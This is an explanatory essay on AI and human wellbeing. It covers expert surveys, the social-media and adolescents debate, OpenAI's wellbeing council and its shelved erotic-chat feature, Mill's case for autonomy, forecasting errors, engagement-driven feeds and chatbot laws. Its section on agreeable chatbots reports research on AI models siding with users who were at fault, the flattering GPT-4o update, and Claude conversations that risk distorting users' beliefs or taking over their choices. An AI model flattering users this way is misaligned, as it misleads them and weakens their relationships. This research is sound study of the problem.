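In February 2025 the World Wellbeing Panel, an international group of wellbeing researchers, asked its members about AI. *Artificial intelligence and wellbeing* (Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues, 2025) contains the 26 replies. Most came from economists, and only one respondent was listed as a psychologist.

| Statement | Completely agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Completely disagree |
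|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI since 2000 have, overall, improved human wellbeing | 1 | 3 | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Strong government regulation of AI is critical to ensuring positive future impacts on wellbeing | 3 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The 17 answers in the middle of the first row are probably the most informative part of the exercise, because they show wellbeing researchers willing to say that they didn't know. David Blanchflower wrote that there was little evidence either way, and Conal Smith knew of no strong evidence.

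Those who did take a side often reasoned from very broad trends. Benjamin, the economist who worked on the weights, agreed completely that AI had helped, because it had raised productivity, which generally improves wellbeing. Paul Frijters disagreed, partly because wellbeing had declined since 2010, the period in which AI came into wide use. Both arguments are weak evidence about AI itself, since many other things affected productivity and wellbeing in those years. Kelsey O'Connor suspected that the answers depended on definitions and on respondents' ideological leanings, as one would expect of one of Alexandrova's mixed claims.

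Some panellists made comments more relevant to the lonely user's problem. Arthur Grimes thought AI's effects had been trivial, because wellbeing depends mostly on relationships, health, material living standards and freedom, and AI had not materially changed any of them. Mariano Rojas feared that a companion chatbot would profit from loneliness without addressing its causes. Either could be right, but neither cited a study of people using such a chatbot.

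Some of the majority who supported regulation did not insist that it be strong. Stephanié Rossouw chose "agree" but wrote that she did not want strong government interference, and Jan Delhey seemed not to mind whether regulation was strong or merely existed. Frijters, the only member who disagreed completely, thought regulation would be impossible to enforce because people can develop AI anywhere in the world. A wellbeing economist has no special authority on that question, which is about politics and technology. According to Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, Barrington-Leigh himself was the only one of the 26 to propose a specific policy, a ban on advertising aimed at people on the basis of their past activity.

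### Teenagers and social media

The panel could blame a lack of evidence about AI. Researchers who study social media and adolescents' mental health have had large surveys for years and still disagree, sometimes about what the same surveys show.

In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 young people in Britain and the United States. Researchers can define wellbeing, measure technology use and adjust for family background in many defensible ways, so they ran the analysis with thousands of combinations of these choices. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in wellbeing between young people, and eating potatoes regularly had nearly as negative an association with wellbeing.

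Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt thought this method hid the problem. In 2022, they and two colleagues reanalysed the surveys, separating social media from television and other screens, and girls from boys. They also objected to some of the adjustments. If social media damages a girl's relationship with her parents, and this makes her unhappy, then comparing only girls who get on equally well with their parents leaves part of the harm out of the estimate. They found a considerably stronger association for girls.

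The two sides also describe similar numbers differently. A correlation of 0.2 sounds trivial when described as explaining only 4% of the variation in an outcome. If half of all girls used social media heavily and half had poor mental health, the same correlation would mean that 60% of heavy users had poor mental health, compared with 40% of light users. If social media use explained 0.4% of the variation, the rates would be about 53% and 47%. Social media may not have caused these differences, because unhappy girls may spend more time online.

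Experiments should help with this, but researchers disagree about those too. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in a 2024 review and found an average effect close to zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed very short experiments with longer ones. They argued that people who give up social media for a day or two may miss it, while people in experiments lasting several weeks tended to feel better. Regrouping studies after seeing the results is risky, but their explanation is plausible enough to test in a new experiment.

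The dispute is partly about what to measure. Haidt argues that smartphones changed teenagers' social lives as a whole, so that even a girl without a phone suffers if her friends no longer meet in person. Comparisons of heavy and light users would miss this harm, as would most experiments on individuals. The psychologist Candice Odgers, a prominent critic of Haidt, thinks the studies show mostly small and mixed associations, and worries that blaming social media distracts people from other causes of mental illness.

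They therefore disagree about which mistake would be worse, as well as about the data. Wellbeing researchers outside the dispute are also divided. On the World Wellbeing Panel, Smith thought the evidence that social media and smartphones harm young people's mental health was fairly robust, while the psychologist Mohsen Joshanloo thought the effect depended on who used social media and how. Governments have acted without waiting for researchers to agree. Australia, for example, has set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on major platforms.

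An official or executive who consults only one of these researchers will get a confident answer and may not realise that an equally qualified researcher would have given a different one. Asking several, including some who disagree, would at least show them which of their decisions depend on the dispute.

### OpenAI's council and the erotic chat decision

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced eight advisers, including several wellbeing researchers. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. The eight, listed in Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, included Przybylski, who is sceptical of claims that technology harms adolescents, and David Bickham, who studies how social media affects young people's mental health. None was a specialist in suicide prevention,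 as *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* noted in its headline.

OpenAI had written in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would help it "define and measure well-being" but that OpenAI remained accountable for its choices. It had already consulted some of the members individually about parental controls, and said that their comments shaped the wording of alerts to parents whose teenager might be in distress.

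The council's first public test was an announcement by Sam Altman. *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Altman said on X that ChatGPT would begin to allow more adult content, including erotica. He also said that OpenAI had managed to mitigate serious mental health issues. The announcement came within hours of the council's introduction and surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman defended the plan by writing, "We are not the elected moral police of the world."

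A month later, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected the heads of AI companies. Amodei said no one had, and treated that as an argument for regulation, whereas Altman had used the same fact to argue for leaving adults alone. Altman's argument has some force against a company that bans things merely because it finds them distasteful. But even after permitting erotica, OpenAI had to decide which scenarios to forbid, how to check users' ages and how much emotional dependence to accept.

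Most of what is known about the next few months comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. The report relies heavily on unnamed sources. According to them, council members had expressed strong reservations, and OpenAI then told them it was going ahead anyway. At a meeting in January 2026, the members were unanimous and furious. They warned that erotic chat could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder describes the council's opposition as a unanimous vote, but the Journal's report mentions no vote.

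The sources also said that OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. Company documents reviewed by the Journal listed compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the displacement of real relationships among the risks. So OpenAI's own staff already knew about the problems the council raised.

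OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the feature would produce only text, which she described as smut rather than pornography, and that the company's age estimates were about as good as the rest of the industry's but would never be foolproof. She said the company trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships with users and had a plan to monitor good and bad long-term effects. OpenAI also had reasons of principle, as some employees worried that a ban on erotica rested on the same logic once used to suppress LGBT content. Altman had suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue, so the company's interests and its stated principle both favored allowing it.

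In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch, planned for the first quarter. It said it was prioritising other products and still intended to release the feature. The unnamed sources added that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the project on hold indefinitely. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, investors thought the likely return did not justify the risk, and employees questioned whether the project fitted OpenAI's mission. The company wanted to wait for long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment, and was shifting its focus to productivity tools.

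The hold was still in place in September 2026, when *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that there was no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. In August OpenAI had also launched a version for teenagers with tighter limits on sexual material (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). The child-safety group Common Sense Media tested that version and judged it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

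The council's advice probably did not decide the matter alone. OpenAI chose to proceed after hearing its members' reservations, and still planned a release after unanimous opposition in January. It changed course only after the age checks had proved unreliable and, according to the Financial Times, investors had objected. Technical trouble explains a delay fairly well, because a company can fix an age check and then launch, but the investors' doubts and the turn towards productivity tools seem more likely causes of an indefinite hold.

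The advice may still have mattered indirectly. Investors could have judged the risk greater because experts had warned of it, and waiting for research on emotional attachment responds directly to one of the council's two main fears. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each reason mattered, since the company has given only one publicly, that it was prioritizing other products.

It is also hard to say whether the council was right. The reported error rate supported its warning about minors. Its warning about dependence remains untested because OpenAI never released the feature, and the poor results of the forecasting tournament are a reason not to treat eight experts' agreement as proof. But if members thought that wrongly allowing erotic chat could contribute to suicides, while wrongly delaying it would mostly disappoint some adults, a fairly small probability of harm would have been enough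 reason to object.

The council continued after the disagreement. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the council on a feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the adult may need support. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety site, the company was still citing the council in April. By June, however, its web page listed only six members, without Przybylski or the psychiatrist Sara Johansen, and gave no reason for their absence.

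In August, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted a Dr Sara Johansen as the company's head of mental health and wellbeing product policy. If she is the former council member, OpenAI has gained an expert closer to its product decisions and lost an outside critic. The public learned of the January objections only from people who spoke anonymously to a newspaper, and an employee usually has even less freedom than an adviser to say that the company ignored her.

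## How well people judge their own wellbeing

When Sam Altman defended erotic chat by saying that OpenAI isn't the world's moral police, he relied on the old idea that adults are the best judges of what is good for them. If that is true, an AI developer hardly needs a theory of wellbeing or a council of experts. It can give people what they ask for, including companionship if they are lonely.

### Mill's argument

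The classic defence of this idea is in *On Liberty* (1859), where the philosopher John Stuart Mill holds that nobody may stop an adult from living as he chooses merely for his own good.

One of Mill's reasons for opposing public interference in purely personal conduct is that each person cares more than anyone else about how his own life goes. Other people, except close friends and family, care very little by comparison. Another reason is that the most ordinary man or woman has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about his or her own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions about people, which may be false or misapplied. Mill thinks the strongest argument is that when the public does interfere, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place, because most people consult their own tastes instead of the other person's good.

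Evidence could count for or against each of these claims, but it can't settle Mill's further claim that letting others force a person into what they think is good for him is far worse than the mistakes he would make if left alone. Evidence could show how many mistakes he would make, but not how bad it is to be forced.

People probably care more about their own wellbeing than a company with hundreds of millions of users does. The claim that they also know more about it is more limited. The lonely user knows how she feels tonight and what her friends said to her. To decide whether to drop them, she also needs some idea of how she'll feel in six months, and knowing how she feels now doesn't guarantee that she can predict this.

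Mill's rule applies only to adults of ordinary understanding, and only to conduct that doesn't harm others. It lets other people offer a person advice and even press it on him. So Mill would accept a chatbot that urges the lonely user to call a friend and then leaves the decision to her. He would object to a law against companion chatbots for adults, since he argued that a ban on selling alcohol restricts the buyer's liberty as well as the seller's.

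### Predicting how one will feel

Psychologists call predictions of one's own future feelings affective forecasting. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert did much of the early research, and one of their best-known studies was about tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or deny academics after several years. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors at one university how happy they would be in the first few years after the decision. On a seven-point scale, they predicted about 5.9 if they got tenure and 3.4 if they didn't. Former assistant professors reported about 5.2 if they had got tenure and 4.7 if they hadn't. The predicted gap was about 2.5 points, and the reported gap was only 0.5.

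Gilbert and Wilson's explanation was that people are good at coming to terms with bad news but don't expect to be. *Time heals all wounds?* describes another explanation, which is that extreme events are easier to remember, so people give them too much weight when they imagine the next one. The paper also reports that Mellers and McGraw found similar exaggeration when people predicted their feelings about grades, pregnancy tests and diets.

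The tenure study compared one group's predictions with another group's reports, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the groups. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* summarises a more general criticism by Linda Levine and colleagues, who argue that much of the error comes from how researchers ask the questions. Suppose a researcher asks someone how she will feel in general after her candidate loses an election. Because the question mentions the election, she may answer how she will feel about the loss. When the researcher later asks how she feels in general, she may be thinking about other things. Levine and colleagues hold that people predict their feelings about the event itself quite accurately. Wilson and Gilbert dispute this, and the size of the bias remains uncertain.

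Errors in predicting feelings vary even in direction. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* cites some studies in which people underestimated how strongly they would feel and others in which they got it right. People can usually tell in advance whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, according to *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, a study of how much people expect to enjoy food. *Using emotion to guide decisions* looked at larger choices, such as which medical training programme or presidential candidate to prefer. People said they relied mostly on how intense they expected their feelings to be, and they predicted intensity better than frequency or duration. Medical students who predicted intensity more accurately were also more satisfied with their programmes several months later, although this is only an association.

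For many decisions, exaggeration does no harm. If the lonely user expects to enjoy an evening with a friend and an evening with the chatbot twice as much as she really will, she will still choose the one she'd enjoy more. But she can choose wrongly if she exaggerates one side of the comparison more than the other. Suppose she expects the awkward phone call to lower her happiness by 5 points and the visit to raise it by 4, so she doesn't call. If the call would really have lowered it by 1 and the visit raised it by 3, she has made a mistake, even though she knew which part would be unpleasant.

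Knowing how other people felt about an experience can help someone predict how they will feel about it. In a 2009 study of speed dating, Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues found that women predicted their enjoyment of a date better if they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the man than if they saw his photograph and profile. This goes against Mill's claim that general information is a poor substitute for a person's own knowledge. A company that knew how thousands of similar users felt after calling a friend might well have something useful to tell this user. But it could give her that information and let her decide, just as the women in the study used what they were told to make their own predictions and nobody chose their dates for them.

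### One user with two sets of preferences

AI systems learn mostly from what people do, and rarely ask them to forecast their own wellbeing. Economists call the preferences that behaviour appears to show "revealed preferences". *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a bowl of crisps at a party to show how behaviour can mislead. A guest eats nearly all the crisps, so the host concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, when she may have been hoping that he would take it away. A company that treats every click as evidence of what users want can make the same mistake, even if it only wants to make them happy.

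Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. She looks at items, such as posts or videos, one after another. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to her reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing with the time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her reflective self wants another.
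- p is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without thinking about it.

At first she is glad to be there. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her. After that she would rather leave, but she can't until an item fails to hook her. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W, because she could be doing something better. Adding the two parts together gives:

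expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and the company tries two changes to the feed. One makes it harder for her to stop looking at the items, and the other keeps her really interested in them for longer.

| Version | p | q | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
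| Harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.944 | 19 | 17 |

Both changes lengthen her visit from 11 items to 19, but one of them removes most of the value she got from it. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell the two changes apart, even with a perfect A/B test. If the result encourages the company to raise p above about 0.91, the net value falls below zero. Her reflective self anticipates this and stops opening the app. The company would see her use rise steadily and then drop to zero.

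In the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, which offers some support for OpenAI's practice of tracking whether people come back. But coming back shows only that the net value is above zero, since she would return to the version worth 1 as well as the version worth 17. And opening a chatbot on a phone already in her hand may be as impulsive as eating the next crisp.

Kleinberg and colleagues also consider items that become more valuable as they become harder to resist. In their model, making such items somewhat harder to resist can leave the user better off. We would need evidence from outside the model to know whether a long evening with a chatbot benefits the user.

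The model also makes a value judgement by treating the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones and giving no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. A hedonist would object that the pleasure of eating crisps counts whichever self feels it. Still, the mathematics shows that a long visit doesn't prove that a user got what she wanted, and even a well-meaning company can be misled by visit length.

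### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what people engage with to what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether the user would reply, share or linger. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

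Overall, people liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm very slightly more than those in the newest-first list, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political tweets less than the list's, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So it was much better at keeping people there than at showing them things they said they wanted.

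The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger and more hostility to the other political side. They made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad and anxious, because a company has reason to keep people in a good mood.

The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets, about twenty per person, by each user's stated preferences. It contained less anger and hostility, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users apparently objected to political abuse mainly when it targeted them or their allies.

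This complicates the idea that companies should just ask people what they want. A considered preference may be a better guide to a user's own good than a click, but acting on it can still harm other people, and Mill's rule doesn't protect conduct that does. When the researchers broke ties in the ranking by favouring tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. So a company can follow users' wishes and still limit the effects on other people.

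The study has important limits. It covered only one point in time, its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and real users don't stop to answer questions about every tweet. It also didn't measure whether anyone's life went better. Participants answered within minutes of reading the tweets, so their stated preferences might have been different a month later.

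### Chatbots that agree with their users

People seem to have similar trouble with advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested how often chatbots side with the user. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

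The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version that endorsed the user's actions or one that disapproved of them. Those given the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

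Participants also rated the agreeable chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it fair or objective, although it was only taking their side. In another of the experiments, people rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but the advice influenced them just as much.

These results fit what happened with the GPT-4o update, when users' approval helped make ChatGPT flatter them. But it is less clear that the agreeable chatbot made anyone worse off. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither assessed who was right. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some people may have been right not to apologise, and the disapproving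 chatbot may have talked others into apologising when they shouldn't have.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral answers as approval. It isn't very surprising that people prefer a chatbot that defends them to one that condemns them. The team also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they ever made up with the other person. But the experiments do show convincingly that users give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them, whether or not the users deserve it.

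Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in ordinary use. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and the team analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. As in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT's voice users, AI models classified the conversations, in this case for three risks: that Claude would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user would hand over her moral judgements to it, or that she would let it make decisions for her that ought to reflect her own values. For example, some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and apparently sent its drafts word for word.

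Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe risk of a distorted view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which would probably include the lonely user's.

The team also found that, in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and returned to say things like "it wasn't me". A company that trained its AI on these users' first reactions would have misjudged what was good for them.

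But most conversations contain no such follow-up. The study mainly measured the potential for harm, and a user who asks for a script may know exactly what she wants to say and just write badly. The people who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The AI classifier was within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but that isn't a very demanding test on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, in which case the users weren't mistaken by their own standards.

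### Do these errors justify paternalism?

People make mistakes about their own good, and companies can profit from those mistakes. Those who favour correcting them can add that a chatbot has to say something, and whatever it says may influence the user. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that people who design choices can't avoid influencing them, so they should steer others towards what those others would themselves judge better, while leaving them free to refuse. A chatbot that mentions a lonely user's friends, but drops the subject if she asks, would fit this description. Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that people are often so bad at pursuing their own aims that governments may sometimes forbid a harmful choice outright.

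Mill would accept some of this. Later in *On Liberty*, he says someone may seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. A system that helps a user stop scrolling when she has said she wants to stop similarly serves an aim she already has. It is harder to justify a fixed rule, like OpenAI's, that protects her friendships even if she doesn't want them.

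Outsiders make mistakes too. The economist Edward Glaeser argued in *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006) that officials have the same biases as everyone else and less reason to overcome them, because they don't live with the results of other people's choices. The same applies to product managers, who may also have to meet a target for daily users. A defender of paternalism therefore has to show both that people err and that those correcting them would err less on the particular choice in question.

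Whether users benefit from being able to switch off a chatbot's advice depends on how well they judge their own needs. Suppose that advice to stay in touch with friends would be good for 80 out of 100 lonely users and bad for the other 20. A chatbot that always gives the advice treats 80 of them well. If users can switch the advice off, and 15 of the 20 it would harm do so, along with 10 of the 80 who need it, the chatbot treats 70 + 15, or 85, of them well. But if only 10 of those it would harm switch it off, along with 20 of those who need it, the total is 60 + 10, or 70. Mill's claim about self-knowledge implies that the first pattern is more likely. A company could test this by following up with the users who switch the advice off, although it would have to decide what counts as treating them well.

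Another reply is that choosing matters even when people choose badly. Mill thought that people develop judgement by using it, as they do muscles. Sharma and colleagues take the related view that each person has to discover her own values, so an AI system that substitutes better ones, however kindly, may still disempower her. On an objective-list theory that includes autonomy, losing a choice is bad for her in itself, and a happier outcome may or may not outweigh that harm. A strict hedonist would count the loss only if it made her feel worse, now or later.

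This reply is a weaker objection to giving advice than to removing an option. A chatbot that tells someone she was unfair to her sister doesn't take any choice away from her. If anything, she can choose better after hearing the other person's side. The agreeable chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments seldom mentioned that side. So a company that stops its chatbot from flattering people isn't being very paternalistic, even if users rate the chatbot lower.

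The arguments for leaving people alone are also weaker for some users. Mill excluded children from his rule against interference, and Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. Someone in that state may lack the ordinary understanding that Mill's rule assumes. A company therefore has good reason to act more protectively when it sees such signs, though this doesn't justify treating everyone as though they were in crisis.

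For other adults, a company can often ask instead of guessing. It could ask the lonely user on a calm morning whether she wants the chatbot to bring up her friends, or ask her after a month whether she is glad she spent the time with it. This is close to Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse on reflection, except that she does the reflecting. She may mispredict her feelings or say what she thinks she ought to want, and many people won't answer at all, so the company would still need a default for them. But a considered answer is better evidence of what she wants than a thumbs-up at midnight, and she can change it later.

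## What elected officials know and have done

A user can tell her chatbot in a calm moment what she wants from it, but she still depends on the company to act on her answer. Elected officials can require the company to do so. They can also forbid designs that nobody asked for and protect children, whom even Mill excluded from his rule against interfering with people for their own good.

### The case for officials

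Voters can remove a legislator who handles chatbots badly, but not the head of ChatGPT. Users can leave, though a lonely user who leaves loses the companionship she came for. Legislators also hear from people who have never used the product, such as the parents of a boy who talks to it all night. Apart from any authority it confers, an election gives officials a reason to care how these people fare.

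A committee whose members know little about loneliness can call a psychologist, the engineer who built the product and a bereaved parent, and question them in public. Many legislatures can also compel witnesses to appear and bring documents. OpenAI's expert council had no such power, and the public learned of its objections only through leaks.

Rules about wellbeing also affect other public aims, such as privacy. To protect children from a chatbot, a company has to find out who is a child, which may mean collecting identity documents or scans of adults' faces. Legislators regularly make trade-offs like this one between privacy and protection, while a product team has little reason to think about anyone except its users.

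Officials can also bind every company at once. In an invented example, two companion apps have 10 million users each. If only one app limits long sessions, it loses 2 million users to the other. If both do, each loses only half a million, who give up on chatbots altogether. Each app's manager might accept losing half a million users for the sake of the rest, but not 2 million, so neither acts alone. A law would let both do what they already think is right. This argument is strong because it doesn't assume that officials understand wellbeing better than the managers do.

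The same power can also spread a mistake to every product. When companies follow different rules, users can leave the worst company and researchers can compare the results.

In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (2025), Mulligan and Bamberger accept that most technical expertise is in private companies and that many policymaking bodies have little. They worry that engineers' detailed design decisions can settle questions of value without outsiders noticing. They want governments to hire more technical staff and keep the choice between competing values public. Mulligan, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, is partly defending her own work, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

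### How well politicians know the public

Officials who claim to speak for the public ought to know what the public wants. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) tested how well candidates for American state legislatures in 2014, many of whom already held seats, knew their districts' views. They asked each candidate what percentage of people in the district would agree with certain policies, and compared the answers with a survey of 56,200 Americans. The 1,803 candidates who took part were about a fifth of those invited.

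| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| A ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Letting police question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

Politicians of both parties thought their districts were more conservative than they were, and Republicans made the larger errors. Politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates, but on all seven policies in the survey the average estimate was too conservative, by 4 to 36 points. Broockman and Skovron suspected that this was because Republican citizens contacted legislators more often, and they expected the bias to change if other people started contacting them more.

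For *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues ran a similar test in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, interviewing 866 politicians face to face in 2018 and 2019. The Swiss politicians judged only their own party's voters, but 488 of the others estimated what the general public thought about eight current proposals. On average, they misjudged which side the majority was on for 2.3 of the eight proposals, while ordinary citizens misjudged 2.7. Their estimates of the percentage on each side were off by 17.6 points, compared with 20.9 for citizens and about 30 for random guesses.

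About 70% of the politicians' mistakes about the majority concerned proposals on which at least 60% of people were on the same side, so close divisions of opinion don't explain most of the mistakes. Politicians judged the opinions of their own party's voters about as badly. Only about one in six of the Canadian and German politicians the researchers approached took part, but the results were much the same in Belgium, where three quarters did.

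More recent work suggests that politicians know more than these figures imply. In *Beyond the mean* (Dias, Lucas and Sheffer, 2026), 788 Canadian municipal politicians estimated where their average constituent stood on a left-right scale, and also drew how all their constituents were spread across it. The averages of their drawings had only about half the conservative bias of their single estimates. Politicians may think of their constituents as groups and find it hard to turn that into one number. The study concerned general ideology, so the error on a particular policy might not shrink as much.

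None of these studies included AI developers, but other powerful people seem to have a similar problem. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Alexander Furnas described research in which unelected officials, lobbyists and media figures overestimated how much the public agreed with them. Technology executives probably do the same.

Legislators' mistakes about public opinion are also easy to fix. Broockman and Skovron cite experiments in which a single poll of a legislator's district changed how legislators voted, though a few dozen phone calls could do the same. Even with an accurate poll, a legislator would learn only what people want from chatbots, and the research on Twitter users and flattering chatbots suggests that people can want things that do them or others little good.

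### How politicians reason

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel the kind of problems psychologists use to reveal reasoning errors. They conclude that politicians are at least as prone to these errors as the people who elect them. The detailed results in the supporting materials are more mixed.

Politicians and citizens differed most on a question about the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because one has already spent money on it. In the scenario, a government has put $500 million into a loan programme for small businesses and has recovered only part of it. The department asks for another $100 million, and projects that it will recover both this sum and the rest of the $500 million. Of the 382 politicians, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens.

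Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), an article by two of the researchers, treats this as a stronger pull towards the sunk-cost fallacy. But someone who trusts the department's projection should vote yes whatever the government has already spent, because if $50 million is missing, the extra $100 million brings back $150 million. Someone committing the fallacy should be keener to continue when more money is missing, but the politicians' support was 86% when $50 million was missing and 81% when $200 million was, a difference small enough to be chance. The politicians may have trusted the department more than citizens did, which could also be a mistake, since its last projection had failed.

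The evidence on framing is better. In the classic problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme will certainly save 200 of them. People are much more willing to gamble on an alternative when told instead that 400 will certainly die, although the outcome is the same. Among the politicians, 41% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 80% when they were described in terms of deaths. For citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%. A legislator might therefore react quite differently to "most users are fine" and "thousands of users are at risk", even when both describe the same data.

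Politicians and citizens answered similarly on other tasks. When choosing between two economic plans, 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens picked whichever plan the question presented as existing policy. Politicians were willing to wait two years for a better-funded community centre if the budget rose from $10 million to about $14.3 million, while citizens wanted about $14.6 million. Mentioning an election made politicians slightly more impatient, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, only about 30% of politicians gave inconsistent answers to the questions about waiting, compared with half of the citizens.

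So politicians seem to reason about as badly as everybody else. This gives little support to the idea that officials should set a chatbot's goals because they are unusually wise. It matters less if the reason for choosing them is that they are accountable, provided that the procedures around them catch some of their mistakes.

### Rules for companion chatbots

Several governments have written wellbeing goals for AI systems into law. New York's law on AI companions, one of the first, took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must have a way to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and must refer that user to a crisis service. They must also remind users of any age that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state passed the law as part of its budget, so legislators voted on it together with many other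 measures.

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, on 13 October 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records final votes of 33 to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly. Most of the law took effect at the start of 2026. Companies must disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and, if they know that a user is a minor, remind the user every three hours to take a break.

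Supporters of the bill relied heavily on individual tragedies. Its sponsor campaigned alongside Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Such a case is a good reason to ask whether a company had any plan for a suicidal child, but it can't show how often chatbots cause harm, or whether it helps to remind users every three hours that they are talking to software. Lonely users presumably know this already, so the reminder may well do nothing for them.

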